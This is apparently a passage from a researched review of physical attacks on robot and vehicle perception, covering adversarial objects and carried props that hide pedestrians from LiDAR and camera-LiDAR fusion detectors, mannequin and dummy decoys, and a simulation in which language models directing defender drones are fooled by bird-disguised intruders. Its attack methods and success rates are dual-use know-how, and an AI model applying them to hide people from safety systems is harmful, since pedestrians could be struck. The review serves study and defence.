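Some detectors also use echo strength to identify objects. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, note that common driving datasets store each point as four numbers, three for its position and one for echo strength. Echo strength values vary a lot between LiDAR models, so a detector may learn a pattern from one sensor that does not hold for another. Few attack studies have looked at echo strength, and Cheng and colleagues set it to zero in their tests to isolate the effect of shape.

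A carried object can change the scan much more than dark cloth can. Each pulse stops at the first opaque surface, so a board in front of the body replaces some of the body's points with its own. In the example from the first section, a person 20 m away returns about 87 points. A board 0.5 m wide and 0.6 m tall in front of the trunk would replace about 31 of them. The total stays the same, but about a third of the points lie on a flat sheet. If the board is wider than the person, it also adds points outside the body's outline.

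### Missing points and missing labels

A person would return no points only if they absorbed nearly all the laser light or reflected it away from the sensor, as a tilted mirror does. The sensor in the example above could register anything with a reflectance over 0.8 per cent at 20 m, including the face, hands and shoes. Even a perfect absorber would block the pulses from reaching the ground and walls behind it, leaving a gap in the scan that a robot can check for. None of the studies in this section hid a person this way.

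These attacks made detectors fail to label points that were in the scan. The effect on the robot's behavior depends on the rest of its software. A robot that keeps a plain obstacle map can still steer around the person.

But some systems discard unlabelled points. Cao, Xiao and colleagues describe one, an early version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It divided the ground into cells, and a neural network gave each cell an "objectness" score for how likely it was to contain part of an object. The software built obstacles only from cells that scored above 0.5. It then dropped any obstacle with three points or fewer, or with an average confidence of 0.1 or less. If the network gave a person's cells low scores, the software could fail to register them as an obstacle of any kind, even if they returned 87 points.

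### Printed shapes and rooftop cargo

Cao, Xiao and colleagues simulated where a LiDAR's pulses would hit a digital 3D object and inserted the resulting points into a real scan of a road. They had a computer adjust the object's surface until Apollo no longer detected the object. They could also adjust the surface to make Apollo mislabel it. They 3D-printed some of the shapes, which consistently misled the detector when scanned by a LiDAR on a moving car.

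The following year, researchers at Uber designed a single, strange piece of rooftop cargo to hide any small vehicle underneath it, in any scene (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*). In simulation, it hid the car from two versions of a detector called PIXOR in 77 and 81 per cent of cases. Cargo designed against PIXOR worked much less well on other detectors, succeeding in 20 per cent of cases against PointRCNN and 8 per cent against PointPillar.

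An unmodified sofa on the roof also hid the car from PIXOR in 23 per cent of cases, and an unmodified canoe did so in 27 per cent. When Tu and colleagues let the computer move each point on the object's surface by up to 3 cm, and shift and turn the object, the figures rose to 69 per cent for the sofa and 60 per cent for the canoe. The researchers suggest that such objects are rare in detectors' training data. When they retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, the success rate of a newly optimised object dropped from 77 to 14 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary scenes.

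Cheng and colleagues retested the 2020 method on five detectors and added a plain sphere on the roof as a control. They measured success as the relative drop in average precision, so their figures are not comparable with the 77 per cent above. On PointPillar, the sphere reduced average precision for 3D boxes by 26 per cent and the 2020 method by 36 per cent. On PV-RCNN, the sphere reduced it by 22 per cent and the 2020 method by only 7 per cent. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any object on the roof. Cheng and colleagues' own version of the method reduced average precision by 44 per cent on PointPillar and 31 per cent on PV-RCNN. They also complain that results are hard to reproduce because few studies share their code.

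The plain-object control gave a clearer result in *LiDAttack* (2024), which describes an indoor test with a real LiDAR. A 3D-printed object next to a bicycle made the detector misidentify the bicycle, while ordinary objects in the same place did not.

### Pedestrians who carry things

The most detailed study of hiding people from LiDAR is *OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers first investigated which properties of a pedestrian affect detection. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gave the simulated car the same sensor arrangement as the car used to record KITTI, a widely used driving dataset.

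They separately changed the pedestrian's shape, which they call topology; its connectivity, meaning how the parts of the body join up; and the strength of the echoes. In a fourth set of tests, they gave the pedestrian objects such as boxes and umbrellas. They ran six detectors on the scans and counted a detection only if the detector's 3D box overlapped the pedestrian's true box by more than 0.5. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians detected in the first of three simulated scenes, with the six-detector average in the last column.

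| Change | PointRCNN | IA-SSD | SAFDNet | VoxelNeXt | HEDNet | PDV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 85.9 |
| Shape | 52.1 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 67.7 |
| Connectivity | 82.4 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 |
| Echo strength | 73.6 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| Carried objects | 37.6 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 21.1 | 30.5 |

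Carried objects were the only change that badly affected all six detectors. In one scene, they cut PointRCNN's detection rate from 89.6 to 37.6 per cent and PDV's from 81.3 to 21.1 per cent. In the other two scenes, the average detection rate dropped from about 87 per cent to 20 per cent in one and 26 per cent in the other.

Changing the shape had a large effect on PointRCNN and IA-SSD but hardly any on VoxelNeXt or PDV. PointRCNN and IA-SSD work directly on individual points, while the other four detectors first sort some or all of the points into small 3D cells, which may make them less sensitive to the exact outline. Changing the echo strength lowered every detector's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, so reflectance matters, but a person could not rely on it to hide.

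In another simulation, the researchers placed blocks over different parts of the body. Covering the torso hid the pedestrian in 80 per cent of cases on average, compared with 78 per cent for the feet and 52 per cent for the head. The researchers think the feet matter because they show where the person touches the ground.

Li, Wang and colleagues then used a computer to search for objects and poses that hide a person. Each candidate began as a short text containing a verb, an object and a position, such as a person holding an umbrella above the head. An AI model turned the text into a 3D figure, and a simulation placed the figure's points in a scan. The search used the detector's score for the figure to choose the next words. To make the results easy to reproduce with real props, they limited the search to 13 kinds of object, including a guitar case, a folding chair and a wheelchair.

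Combinations optimised against PointRCNN hid the figure from the six detectors in 88 per cent of cases on average, compared with 71 per cent for random combinations. Most of the effect therefore came from carrying something at all, rather than from the optimisation. Detectors could also miss people who aren't attackers, such as a musician carrying an instrument or someone moving furniture.

### The test with a real LiDAR

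For the physical test, Li, Wang and colleagues parked a car with a 128-beam LiDAR on a test field for self-driving vehicles. They collected about 5,000 real scans and used them to train the detectors further, which makes it unlikely that an unfamiliar sensor caused the misses. One of the five participants carried the objects, and the researchers tested ten poses as this person walked towards the car.

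An attack counted as a success if the detector produced no box for the person, or one whose overlap with the true box was below 0.1. The success rate was 82 to 91 per cent across the six detectors. It was higher with 32 beams, at 91 to 96 per cent, because a sparser scan contains fewer points on the body. It fell to 72 to 83 per cent when the person walked across the car's path instead of towards it. Whether it was sunny or cloudy changed the rate by less than 3 percentage points for any detector.

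These results show that carried objects can mislead detectors on real scans, but they come from one site, one parked car and a few people. The table of physical results has no row for the same person with empty hands or with the same objects in random positions, so it is unclear how many of the misses the chosen poses caused. In simulation, the success rate also varied considerably with distance, so a robot might detect the person at some point as it approaches.

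Although the paper's title uses the word "vanish", the person and the objects together may have returned more LiDAR points than the person alone. The tests involved only LiDAR, and a camera might have easily detected a pedestrian with a guitar case, unless the case hid too much of the body.

### One object against both sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) questioned the assumption that an attacker cannot deceive both sensors at once. Changing an object's shape affects both, because moving part of its surface shifts the LiDAR points on it and changes its outline and shading in the camera image.

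They began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would look in a real camera image and a real LiDAR scan of the same road. Each sensor had its own detector. In simplified form, the computer searched for the shape *S* that minimises

average over *t* of [*s*(camera, *S*, *t*) + *s*(LiDAR, *S*, *t*)] + *λ* × roughness(*S*),

where *s* is a detector's confidence score for the object and *t* is its position and rotation. The number *λ* sets how much weight the computer gives to a smooth, printable surface. No corner of the model could move more than 2 cm in any of the three directions, so the cone looked merely a little worn. In a survey of 105 people, participants generally found it as innocent as an ordinary cone.

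The LiDAR half of the sum was difficult to optimise. Apollo's software counts the points in each cell, and a point is either inside a cell or outside it. A small change in the surface therefore usually has no effect on the count, while a slightly larger one makes it jump, so the count does not indicate how to adjust the surface. Cao, Wang and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve, which let the computer calculate the effect of every small change. A search method that did not use this calculation produced a successful cone in only 9 per cent of scenes, and random dents of similar size worked in 8 per cent.

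Their own method succeeded in all 100 scenes with the cone, all 100 with a bench, and 91 to 97 per cent of scenes with a child-sized toy car. They counted a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have recovered it. The cone also worked in over 95 per cent of cases at simulated distances between 5 and 35 m.

The physical tests were more limited. On a real road, the researchers drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around a plain box 75 cm across, and around a printed, misshapen one of the same size. The detector found the plain box in 84 of 99 scans and the misshapen one in 1 of 108. They then lost access to the car, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together on a model road in their laboratory, using cones about 15 cm tall, less than a sixth of full size. The system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, while both detectors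 missed the altered cone at 18 of 20.

In a driving simulator, a vehicle running Apollo at 30 km/h stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. The altered cone was solid and returned laser pulses, but the software did not treat it as an unlabelled obstacle. A robot's designers therefore have to build in and test the ability to avoid unlabelled objects.

The attack required full knowledge of both detectors, although toy cars designed for one pair of detectors also worked on other pairs in about 75 per cent of cases. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested only late fusion with fixed rules and left learned fusion for later work. None of their objects was a person or something a person could wear, and a moving body would be harder to control than a rigid cone.

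### Errors that coincide

The case for a second sensor often rests on a multiplication. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss 10 per cent of people. The chance that both miss the same person is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(camera misses) × *P*(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses).

If the errors are independent, the LiDAR still misses 10 per cent of the people whom the camera misses, so both sensors miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of people. If one deception causes many of the errors, the LiDAR might miss 70 per cent of the people whom the camera misses, and both sensors would then miss 0.10 × 0.70 = 7 per cent. If the LiDAR missed everyone whom the camera missed, adding it would not reduce the share of people missed.

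| In 1,000 encounters | Independent errors | Errors with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect the person | 810 | 870 |
| Only the camera misses | 90 | 30 |
| Only the LiDAR misses | 90 | 30 |
| Both miss | 10 | 70 |

Each sensor misses 100 people in both columns, so testing the sensors separately could not distinguish the two situations. The sensors disagree in 180 cases in the first column and 60 in the second. An engineer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore prefer the second system, although it misses seven times as many people.

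An attacker who uses separate tricks to fool the camera and the LiDAR has to make both work at the same moment. A single misshapen object avoids this timing problem because both sensors measure the same surface.

### Newer fusion detectors

Many recent systems merge camera and LiDAR data in a single neural network that learns from examples how much to rely on each. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested one such network, MambaFusion, and a separate camera detector, YOLOv10x. The researchers inserted computer-generated pedestrians into street scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, placing them 5 to 15 m in front of the car and facing in four directions. In this black-box attack, a language model repeatedly edited the text that described the pedestrian's shape and clothing, and kept the edits that lowered the detectors' scores.

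The table shows the percentage of cases in which the detectors missed the pedestrian.

| Pedestrian optimised against | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Camera detector | 78 | 23 | 20.3 |
| Fusion detector | 15 | 87 | 13.7 |
| Both | 68 | 96 | 64 |

When Li, Du and colleagues tested the same pedestrians on another fusion network, BEVFusion, it missed them in 99 per cent of cases, about as often as MambaFusion had. However, all the LiDAR points came from a simulation and nobody built a physical version. The attack also needed up to 800 queries to the detectors for each scene, which an attacker could make only with a copy of the software or access to its output.

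The scoring method probably exaggerates the fusion detector's failures. A detection counted only if its 3D box and the true one had an overlap (intersection over union) of more than 0.5. If a box of the right size is off by a distance *d* along a side of length *w*, the overlap is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*), which falls to 0.5 when *d* is a third of *w*. For a person 0.6 m wide, an error of 20 cm therefore turns a detection into a miss. A robot that kept a sensible distance would still have avoided some of the people counted as missed. The camera detector had to meet the same threshold, but with 2D boxes in the image, where an error in distance has much less effect. This may be one reason the fusion detector missed more of the ordinary pedestrians.

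The table also contains a realistic example of the correlated-error problem. The camera detector missed 5 per cent of ordinary pedestrians and the fusion detector missed 20 per cent. Both missed 1 per cent, exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent, so tests with ordinary people would not reveal the problem. Now suppose that one encounter in ten involves a pedestrian optimised against both detectors. The camera detector would miss 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 68 = 11.3 per cent of all pedestrians, and the fusion detector would miss 27.6 per cent by the same calculation. If the errors were independent, both detectors would miss 3.1 per cent of pedestrians, the product of these rates, but they would in fact both miss 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 64 = 7.3 per cent.

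Some fusion detectors also use earlier scans, which makes them harder to deceive. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, which combine the current LiDAR scan with nine and ten earlier ones, respectively. The car moves between scans, so its pulses hit different parts of the object each time. An attack that works only from the car's current position may therefore leave evidence of the object in the earlier scans. To address this, Cui and colleagues simulated what the sensors would have recorded from every earlier position and optimised a traffic cone against the whole sequence. With full access to the detectors, they suppressed detection of the cone in simulation.

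This kind of memory is short. The LiDAR in nuScenes scans 20 times a second, so nine earlier scans cover less than half a second. Those scans might help if a person has just raised a board in front of their body, but not if the person has been carrying it for several seconds.

### When one sensor overrules the other

Fusion is most useful when a deception changes something that only one sensor measures. A patterned shirt can hide its wearer from a camera while the LiDAR still records a normal human shape. Even clothing that defeats both visible and thermal cameras leaves that shape mostly unchanged. In both cases, the robot can still detect the wearer if its software accepts a detection from LiDAR alone.

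When software merges camera and LiDAR data by a fixed rule, it is easy to see whether it will drop a person whom only one sensor detects. This is harder to predict when a neural network merges the data, because it does not follow such a rule. As a simplified example, suppose a robot takes a weighted average of two confidence scores and discards anything below 0.5. A person in a patterned shirt gets 0.9 from the LiDAR and 0.2 from the camera. With equal weights, the average is 0.55 and the robot reports the person. If the camera has a weight of 0.7 because it was more reliable in training, the average is 0.41 and the person disappears from the robot's map, even though the LiDAR detected them clearly.

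Real networks combine hundreds of intermediate values instead of two scores, but they can fail in a similar way. When Li, Du and colleagues optimised a pedestrian against the fusion detector alone, the fusion detector missed the pedestrian in 87 per cent of cases, while the separate camera detector missed only 15 per cent. The image still contained enough information to find most of these pedestrians, but the fusion detector did not use it.

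*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a related failure with radar in place of LiDAR. Distorting the camera's image changed the network's representation of the scene so much that the change outweighed the radar's contribution, and moderate distortion was enough to cause severe errors. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe the reverse case, an attack that sent false laser pulses to the LiDAR and left the camera alone, yet still defeated every detector tested, including those that used both sensors. Both attacks interfere with a sensor's signal, so they are not physical illusions, but they show how much one bad input can harm a system that combines sensors.

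Khan and colleagues point out that the method for reconciling conflicting data can itself become a point of failure. A robot can reduce this risk by keeping a separate detector for each sensor alongside the fusion network, and by slowing down when any of them detects a person. In Li, Du and colleagues' test, accepting a detection from either detector would have reduced the misses from 87 to 13.7 per cent for the fusion-optimised pedestrian, but only from 96 to 64 per cent for the pedestrian optimised against both.

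## How do mannequins and disguises make a robot see the wrong thing?

A mannequin makes a robot report a person because it has the features that detectors use to find people. A disguise gives a real object the features of another class, as when a drone is made to look like a bird. Neither needs a pattern computed for a particular detector.

### Why decoys work on unfamiliar detectors

An adversarial pattern exploits the quirks of one detector or a few similar ones, so it often fails on others, whereas a decoy relies on what detectors have in common. Person detectors all learn from examples of people, so they give high scores to a head above shoulders, a trunk and a pair of legs, all of which a mannequin has at the right size.

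LiDAR detectors make ordinary mistakes for a similar reason. *FFAM* (2024) describes a method for tracing which points lead a detector to its decisions. On average, the patterns behind false detections resembled those behind correct ones. Pedestrians made up about 12 per cent of correct detections but 35 per cent of false ones, and the rest were cars and cyclists. Some of the false pedestrians may have been real people, because a badly placed box also counted as false. The points in false detections were only about a third as dense as in correct ones, which fits the earlier observation that sparse, distant scans help a deceiver.

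Some detectors report a person where there isn't even a human shape. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a text query names, on forest scenes with no people in them. When the query named only people, 63 to 79 per cent of the false detections from three of the detectors overlapped people's belongings. A fourth detector, GLIP, produced about 21 false people per image at a confidence threshold of 0.25, but only about 6 per cent of these were on belongings. Adding the belongings to the query substantially reduced false detections for several detectors, probably because it gave them a better class to choose. Naming mannequins in the query might help in the same way, though a mannequin looks much more like a person than a bag does.

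### How training data treat artificial people

Mannequins and pictures of people are common in street scenes, so anyone building a training dataset has to decide how to label them. Annotators for *CityPersons* (2017) searched each image for posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and marked them as "ignore regions". *WiderPerson* (2019) follows a similar rule and has 13,433 ignore regions in 13,382 images, or about one per image.

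Developers usually leave ignore regions out of both training and scoring, so a detector gets no penalty for reporting a mannequin as a person and no examples that would teach it the difference. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for software that tracks people, likewise has no penalty for detecting or missing dolls, mannequins and photographs of people. An earlier version of the benchmark set such figures apart because they "might cause a strong detection response" (*Tracking the Trackers*, 2017).

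*Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces a different rule from the driverless-car company Waymo, whose annotators leave mannequins, statues, billboards and posters unlabelled. Training software normally treats anything unlabelled as background, so a detector that reports a mannequin as a person makes an error and can learn from it. How much it learns depends on how many mannequins are in the data and how closely they resemble the attacker's.

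A detector can therefore score well on several of these benchmarks and still classify every mannequin as a person. Direct tests of current detectors on ordinary shop mannequins appear to be scarce. The best published evidence comes from dummies built for car safety tests.

### What each kind of decoy reproduces

A decoy has to match a person only in the properties that the robot's sensors measure. The table compares four kinds of decoy.

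| Property and sensor | Flat picture | Unheated mannequin | Heated mannequin | Moving test dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (visible-light camera) | Yes, from near the front | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Depth (LiDAR, stereo camera) | No, all points lie on one sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat (thermal camera) | No | No, usually close to air temperature | Yes, if skin and clothing both match | Only in heated versions |
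| Radar return (radar) | Depends on the backing | Often too weak if plastic or foam | Often too weak if plastic or foam | Close to a person's |
| Gait (camera, radar) | No | No | No | Legs, and arms on some models |
| Breathing (sensitive radar) | No | No | No | Not normally |

The last row matters mainly for robots that check for vital signs.

A flat, life-size photograph of a person can fool a single camera because, from straight ahead, it produces almost the same image as the person. It becomes less convincing as the robot moves around it. From 80 degrees to the side, a picture 50 cm wide appears only 9 cm wide, while a real body would appear perhaps 25 cm wide.

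Two cameras side by side can measure depth, but not well at long range. The error in distance is roughly

Δ*r* ≈ *r*² *δ* / (*f* *b*),

where *r* is the distance, *δ* the error in matching the two images, *f* the focal length in pixels and *b* the gap between the cameras. Take two of the 1,920-pixel cameras from the first section, which have a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, and put them 20 cm apart. With a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is 30 cm at 20 m. This is more than the depth of a body, so the robot could not tell a flat cut-out from a person. At 5 m the error is only 2 cm, and the missing depth is easy to measure.

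LiDAR typically measures distance to within a few centimetres, even at 20 m. A poster on a wall makes a poor decoy because it doesn't stand out from the wall in a point cloud. A free-standing cut-out is better because it has a human outline. At 40 m, where a person returns only about 22 points, little in the scan distinguishes the cut-out from a real body.

An ordinary mannequin most obviously lacks body heat, but how much this matters depends on the weather and the clothing. In the earlier example, with air at 20 °C, the outside of a light coat was at 28.7 °C on a person and would be at about 20 °C on a mannequin. If the air is at 0 °C and the person wears thick winter clothing with a thermal resistance of 0.4 m²K/W, the same formula gives only 6.6 °C for the outside of the clothing, which leaves much of the visible difference in the face and any other bare skin. When the air is close to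 skin temperature, an unheated mannequin may look much like a person.

A heated mannequin has to reproduce this pattern of warm skin and cooler clothing. *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets for Use in Autonomous Emergency Brake System Testing*, by Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues, specifies that a test dummy's skin must be at 32 °C, give or take 2 degrees, including under the clothes. Real clothes worn over the warm skin then reach roughly the right surface temperature. Visible parts of the stand must stay within 5 degrees of the air temperature so that the thermal camera does not pick them up.

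### Dummies for testing emergency brakes

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when its sensors detect someone in its path. Engineers cannot test it with real people, so they use dummies that a car will detect as a person and can hit without serious damage. Though not made for deception, these dummies are the best-documented artificial people, because their makers have to show that cameras, LiDAR and radar respond to them as they would to a pedestrian.

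The main international standard for these mannequins is ISO 19206-2, part of *Road vehicles* (2018). It describes an adult based on an average man walking and a child based on a six- or seven-year-old running. The adult leans forward by about 5 degrees and the child by about 12. Their skin must be the colour of human skin and must not shine, and the standard recommends a black long-sleeved T-shirt and blue jeans for camera tests. The clothes should be loose but not flutter. Hitting a mannequin at 60 km/h should cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car.

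A moving dummy's legs must follow the normal phases of a human step, but its arms don't have to move. Its radar echo should be comparable to that of a real pedestrian of the same size. To check this, engineers measure the echoes from real people, set upper and lower limits from the results, and see whether the dummy's echo stays between them.

The standard makes thermal requirements optional and states that the dummies commonly used in 2018 lacked a human heat signature. The manufacturer 4activeSystems now advertises a heated adult dummy for night tests with infrared cameras. ISO marked the 2018 standard for revision in October 2024. A newer part of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), covers smaller children, including how they reflect the ultrasound that many cars use for parking sensors.

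### Matching a person on radar

The strength of an object's radar echo depends on its radar cross-section, which engineers express as an area. They usually give it in decibels relative to one square metre, or dBsm:

*σ*(dBsm) = 10 log₁₀(*σ* / 1 m²).

In 2012, researchers measured two people and several dummies on a turntable at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. From these measurements, Lemmen and colleagues recommend that adult dummies have an average radar cross-section of −4.5 dBsm (about 0.35 m²) at 23 to 28 GHz and −5.5 dBsm (about 0.28 m²) at 76 to 81 GHz, the two bands that car radars use.

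Real people vary a good deal around these averages. At the higher frequencies, one of the two people measured −6.1 dBsm in cotton clothes and −3.5 dBsm in a thick raincoat, an increase of about 80 per cent in area. The echo also depends on the body's orientation to the radar. To recognise all real people as human, a robot therefore has to accept a wide range of echoes, which makes it easier for a dummy to pass.

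A dummy that will be seen from several directions has to match more than a person's average radar echo. Hard foam reflects radio waves weakly, so manufacturers add reflective material. Lemmen and colleagues compared a dummy that had a few small reflective patches with one whose whole surface reflected. The patched dummy's echo fluctuated more as the dummy turned, while the other dummy's echo was distributed much like a person's.

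The US road safety agency, NHTSA, tested how consistently modern dummies reflect radar. *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation* (Rossman, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on new adult and child dummies from 4activeSystems. A robotic cart with two car radars drove towards each dummy from 40 m to 4 m away. The researchers repeated this in ten sessions, with the dummy facing four directions, and took the dummy apart between sessions.

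Rossman and colleagues compared the echoes with example limits from the ISO standard. From the side, the adult dummy stayed within the limits at all distances, in all ten sessions and for both radars. From the front and back, it did so in 29 of 40 measurements, and in the worst case for only 35 per cent of the approach. The child dummy's echo also varied moderately between sessions, from all four directions. The researchers attribute the variation to the dummies because the radars' calibration remained stable. However, the limits came from a graph for an unspecified radar, so an echo outside them might still be natural for a different radar.

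*Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests* compares a dummy with real people and concludes that the dummy can stand in for them at 5 to 15 m but differs from them more at longer range. A dummy can therefore look like a person on camera at a distance where its radar echo is noticeably different.

### Standing still and walking

Radar can also measure how the parts of a body move. A surface that approaches at speed *v* shifts the frequency of the echo by

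*f* = 2*v*/*λ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, about 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. A person who walks towards the radar at 1.4 m/s produces a shift of about 720 Hz from the trunk. Each foot stops on the ground and then swings forward at perhaps 4 m/s, so its shift varies between zero and about 2,050 Hz. This spread of frequencies is called the micro-Doppler effect. A rigid mannequin on a moving platform produces only the 720 Hz shift, which is why the ISO standard requires dummies with moving legs to reproduce the human spread.

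Cameras can also use gait. Lemmen and colleagues note that the more advanced camera systems of the time already used expected leg movements to recognise pedestrians. A detector that examines each image separately cannot track leg movement, so standing still does not make a mannequin in a walking pose any less likely to be detected as a pedestrian.

A robot that recognized people only by a clear walking signal would reject most mannequins, but it would also miss people who were waiting, crouching or injured. It might miss slow walkers too. *Pedestrian recognition using automotive radar sensors* (Bartsch et al., 2012) points out that a slow pedestrian's radar data can be almost identical to those of a small fixed object such as a traffic sign.

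### How vehicles respond to dummies

The closest thing to a direct test of detectors on mannequins took place at a workshop in Germany in July 2012. Lemmen and colleagues describe how engineers used 16 vehicles to evaluate seven adult dummies and five child dummies. The vehicles carried a mix of single and stereo cameras, radar, a thermal camera and a sensor that measures distance with near-infrared light. All the dummies wore the same jeans and shirt.

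The engineers watched how each vehicle's sensors responded and marked the dummy from 1 (very similar to a human) to 4 (not comparable). Dummies that came closer to the specifications got better marks. Posture had a particularly clear effect, as vehicles more easily recognised dummies in the specified mid-stride pose. They recognised child dummies less well than adult ones. The detectors' confidence levels largely agreed with the marks, but the marks were subjective and the background varied between tests.

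In a second round of tests, the engineers selected four vehicles for detailed analysis. The hardest test used a child dummy that ran out from behind parked cars. Only one vehicle reacted, and in one set of runs at 20 km/h it cut its speed by 10 km/h before the impact. The dummy was visible so late that the other vehicles may have had too little time to react.

A dummy can thus fool a vehicle's sensors and make it brake. But these vehicles were from more than a decade ago, and experts had designed the dummies to match the vehicles' sensors. An ordinary plastic mannequin might work less well against a car with radar, but just as well against a drone with only a visible-light camera, like some of the drones that battlefield mannequins are meant to confuse.

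### Intruders disguised as birds

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) reports a test of disguises on GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper, less capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both language models that can also process images.

In their simulation, four defending drones protect an area for 40 seconds against four intruders. A bird and two civilian drones also fly towards the area but cannot harm it, and a defender that hits any of these is lost. Once a second, a language model receives the position and velocity of each known object as text, along with a picture of the object, and decides what to pursue.

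The researchers organised the teams in two main ways. In a commander team, one model assigns tasks to all the defenders. In a consensus team, each defender has its own model, which influences the defender's bid for each task, and an auction then assigns the tasks. A commander "drops" an intruder by assigning no defender to it. In a consensus team with high authority, the models can set the value of each pursuit, and a model drops an intruder by setting that value to zero.

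In the first version, which showed the intruders as attack drones, GPT-6.1 Sol distinguished them well from the harmless objects. In the consensus team, it dropped birds in all its answers and civilian drones in 91 per cent of them. Neither of its teams lost a defender to a bird or a civilian drone.

Ullah and colleagues then replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from taxidermy birds, which researchers have made to monitor wildlife. The intruders started from the same positions, and the rest of the input had the same form. The photographs made it clear that the birds were artificial. Two showed the drone in someone's hand, one showed it on an office desk, and none showed it in flight.

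In a third version, the prompt included the sentence "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds." The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Measure | Attack-drone pictures | Bird-drone pictures | Bird-drone pictures and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders dropped, consensus team | 1% of answers | 59% | 0% |
| Intruders dropped, commander team | 16% of decisions | 61% | 25% |
| Intruders destroyed, consensus team | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
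| Intruders destroyed, commander team | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The disguise needed no optimisation against either model. Ullah and colleagues contrast it with a 3D-printed turtle whose makers computed its surface so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. The bird drones worked because they resembled birds, just as a mannequin works as a decoy because it resembles a person.

The models also received the intruders' velocity as text, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the simulation could. In four of the five team configurations, the models dropped or gave low priority to these fast intruders in 10 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the team, which was less often than for slower ones. A misleading picture often outweighed the independent measurement of speed, much as one bad sensor can outweigh a good one in a fusion network.

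### How far the bird result goes

Nobody flew a disguised drone in this study, and the pictures were reference photographs, not views from a defender's camera. This could have made the disguise look better or worse than it would in reality. The photographs show mechanical parts that would be invisible at long range. If one unit of distance in the simulation represents 10 m, as the researchers suggest, a defender can sense objects up to 350 m away. At that distance, a bird drone with a 1 m wingspan would be only about five pixels wide on the camera from the first section. But video would show how the drone moves, and unnatural wingbeats might give it away.

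A drone in someone's hand or on a desk may also look harmless for reasons unrelated to birds. Ullah and colleagues did not require the models to identify each object, so they inferred mistakes from what the models chose to pursue. Even with attack-drone pictures, the commander left intruders without a pursuer in 16 per cent of its decisions, so the rise of 45 percentage points is a better measure of the disguise's effect than the full 61 per cent.

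Each result comes from only five starting arrangements, with four intruders in each. The percentages count repeated decisions about the same 20 intruders, so they are less certain than if each decision were independent, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. The simulation is also two-dimensional, its sensors measure position and velocity without error, and it pauses while the models answer. A real defender would have to act during that delay, which was typically 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol.

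The warning helped the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, much less. Even with the warning, it dropped 42 per cent of the disguised intruders when it was commander. In a consensus team that could lower an intruder's priority but not drop it, the model gave low priority to 56 per cent.

GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement has two possible explanations. The warning may have led it to examine the pictures more carefully and notice the mechanical parts. It may instead have made the model suspicious of everything that looked like a bird. A simple calculation shows how suspicion alone could change its decisions. Let *p* be the probability that an apparent bird is an intruder, *L* the cost of letting an intruder through and *C* the cost of wasting a defender on a bird. Pursuit is worthwhile if

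*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If letting an intruder through is nine times as bad as wasting a defender, the model should pursue anything that looks like a bird but has more than a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of being an intruder. A warning can raise *p* above 10 per cent even if the model classifies the picture exactly as before.

Measuring how often a warned model also chases real birds would distinguish the two explanations. Chasing things that looked like birds was a good strategy in this simulation because each episode had four disguised intruders and only one real bird. Around a real airfield, almost everything that looks like a bird is a bird, so the same strategy would soon use up the defenders.

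## What happened when people tried these tricks on machines in the field?

Most field reports describe attempts to deceive human viewers of drone video rather than autonomous machines. Detection software was clearly the target in three cases: a US military test, an artist's shirt and a patterned car. In Ukraine, both armies use dummies and thermal cloaks, and some observers think a few of these tricks target drones that choose what to attack. The reports contain no success rates against such drones.

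### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known story comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre's book on military AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to train it. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot before it detected them.

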